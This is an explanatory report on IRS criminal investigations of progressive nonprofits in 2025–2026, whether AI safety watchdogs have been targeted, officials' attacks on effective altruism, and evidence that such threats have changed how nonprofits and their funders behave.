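On 17 November, The New York Times reported on an internal IRS memo showing that the agency had begun at least four criminal investigations as part of the campaign that followed Charlie Kirk's murder. This is stronger evidence than the account of the blueprint, because reporters saw pages of an official document. But according to the passage Political Wire quotes, those pages do not identify the subjects or give the investigations' current status.

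*The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) reports second-hand that IRS officials worked with the FBI on demonstrations outside Delaney Hall, an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey. They reviewed protesters' financial information, including Venmo payment records, and looked at organisations that the administration believed were funding the protests. The memo also indicated that facial recognition and a tattoo database had helped officials identify some demonstrators.

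Those details resemble the work of the Special Service Staff, which also began with activism and then looked at money. The present partnership differs in that the IRS has publicly acknowledged it and describes its subject as violence. The investigations may also rest on evidence of serious crimes that the memo's readers did not see. Without the case files, nobody outside the government can tell whether the investigators were interested in lawful payments, such as paying for a bus to a lawful protest, or criminal ones, such as knowingly paying someone to attack a guard.

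The Times called the investigations "the clearest sign yet" that Trump had drawn the IRS into enforcing his political agenda. The government could dispute that interpretation and say the IRS is only enforcing the law against people who fund violence. The Times's wording also suggests that the larger plan of revocations had not produced a comparable public result by mid-November.

American Oversight, which litigates over public records, represents the nonprofit Protect Democracy in lawsuits against the IRS and the Treasury for more documents. One of the lawsuits seeks records that would show whether the White House has tried to direct the IRS against political opponents. The IRS may be able to withhold much of the material while its investigations are open.

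### Whether AI watchdogs have been targets

As of early December 2026, no AI watchdog group or technology research group was publicly known to be under an IRS examination or criminal tax investigation because of its work. An examination could be under way without the public knowing, because Section 6103 stops the IRS from announcing it and a group may keep quiet to avoid frightening its donors. The subjects of the four criminal investigations are unnamed, but nothing published about them points to AI, and the reported details concern immigration protests.

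The closest named cases are MediaJustice, which campaigns on technology and racial justice, and the Athena Coalition, which brings together critics of Amazon. Both also oppose data centers. Fox News reports that an advocacy group named them, along with the Sierra Club and other environmental organisations, in a letter to lawmakers about nonprofits that had received and spent millions opposing such projects. Fox News acknowledges that it is unclear whether donors gave the money for that purpose.

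The Post reported that officials considered acting against both groups, which does not mean that the IRS has examined either. It is unclear whether their views on technology were the reason, since the senators describe the wider list as "anti-corporate" and labour-aligned organisations, and Athena would fit that description even if it had never mentioned data centers. Neither group mainly studies whether advanced AI models are safe.

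In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent. His letter did not concern tax. A letter from a senator can lead to an inquiry but does not itself open one.

### Officials' attacks on effective altruism

Much of the hostility towards AI safety groups concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them work on AI safety because they think advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the movement's wealthier supporters fund much of the research on AI safety.

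In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would help it. The attacks broadened in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 15 September that senior administration figures had targeted the effective altruism movement that week. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

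Officials may argue that fear of AI is exaggerated and that regulation would help China. They may also criticise rich donors who fund one side of a policy debate, as Democrats often do with conservative donors. Forlini says the attacks are meant to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. That is an ordinary political aim, and the First Amendment does not bar officials from insulting a movement.

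In the one case on record so far, hostile words about effective altruism accompanied government action. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military as he announced measures that Judge Lin later ruled unlawful. Those measures relied on purchasing rules and orders to federal agencies, and they targeted a company rather than a nonprofit. No comparable tax measure against an AI safety nonprofit is known.

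If that changed, the AI safety field might be exposed, because many of its groups rely on a few large funders. Officials could affect dozens of organisations by frightening one funder, without sending any of those organisations a letter. The largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. The Next Web wrote that its early sympathy with effective altruism "made it a target", and its head, Berger, accepts that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage".

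If the IRS later examined a safety group, the group's lawyers would quote these attacks. Olson similarly says that Trump's and Vice President J.D. Vance's descriptions of nonprofits as "bogus" or a "cancer" have no real legal content, except perhaps as evidence of hostility in a later case. The group's lawyers would still need to connect such statements to the people who selected it for examination.

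### Do threats alone change what nonprofits do?

Samuel Handwerger, a tax policy professor at the University of Maryland whom Olson quotes, ranked the dangers of the Treasury plan to the named groups: banks closing accounts first, nervous donors second, the cost of an examination third, and revocation "a distant fourth". The ranking is one expert's judgement, but it fits how small charities work. Suppose the five-person watchdog group spends $600,000 a year and gets $200,000 of that from one foundation. If the foundation postpones its grant until the political climate improves, the group might have to dismiss two people even though its tax exemption is not at risk.

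The most detailed evidence of changed behaviour is Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*, based on interviews in late 2025. Many groups had hired more lawyers, and staff at several said they now routinely used encrypted messages. A director at a climate nonprofit said the group was looking at ways to move money abroad. The head of a fiscal sponsor planned to turn each of its projects into a separate company, so that an investigation of one would not endanger the others.

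A few people spoke under their own names. Christine Neumann-Ortiz of Voces de la Frontera, an immigrants' rights group, said the group had taken "heightened security measures". Nat Chioke Williams of the Hill-Snowdon Foundation thought the government wanted to divert groups' attention and money to protecting themselves. His foundation was nonetheless preparing grants to groups under threat, so funders do not all respond to fear in the same way.

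Nonprofits can raise money by telling supporters that they are under attack, while the administration's allies prefer to describe the pressure as a search for crime. A report by the Capital Research Center, a conservative nonprofit, included Voces de la Frontera and suggested investigations and the loss of tax exemptions. The center's president, Scott Walter, rejected "any claim that this is speech suppression" and said the report showed "smoke" that the authorities could reasonably check for fire. He also admitted that it contained no evidence a prosecutor could use.

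Other reporting is consistent with this but gives no numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Nonprofits Brace for Trump-Driven Criminal Tax Scrutiny* (2025) reported that in November 2025 nonprofits were checking that they properly monitored their donations and grants, and strengthening their contacts in Congress. The administration could fairly call better grant monitoring an improvement. Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026) reported that by June 2026 advocates were warning of a chilling effect as the House Ways and Means Committee investigated groups' funding.

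These accounts are good evidence that threats have made some groups spend time and money on defence, but they don't reliably show how common this is or how much it costs, because reporters chose whom to interview and most of the executives were anonymous. Some of the security spending may also be a response to threats from private individuals after Kirk's murder. There is even less evidence that groups have stopped saying things. The best comes from non-tax court cases involving Media Matters, which dropped stories about the FTC, and noncitizen researchers, who took their names off a report.

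Form 990 could eventually provide a better measure, because many groups must list their legal fees on it. Researchers could compare those fees before and after September 2025 for groups that officials had named and similar groups that they had not. Comparing grants to the two sets of groups would show whether funders had withdrawn. The Talking Points Memo interviews covered causes including immigration, climate change, democracy and civil rights, so their limited evidence cannot establish how AI watchdogs have responded.
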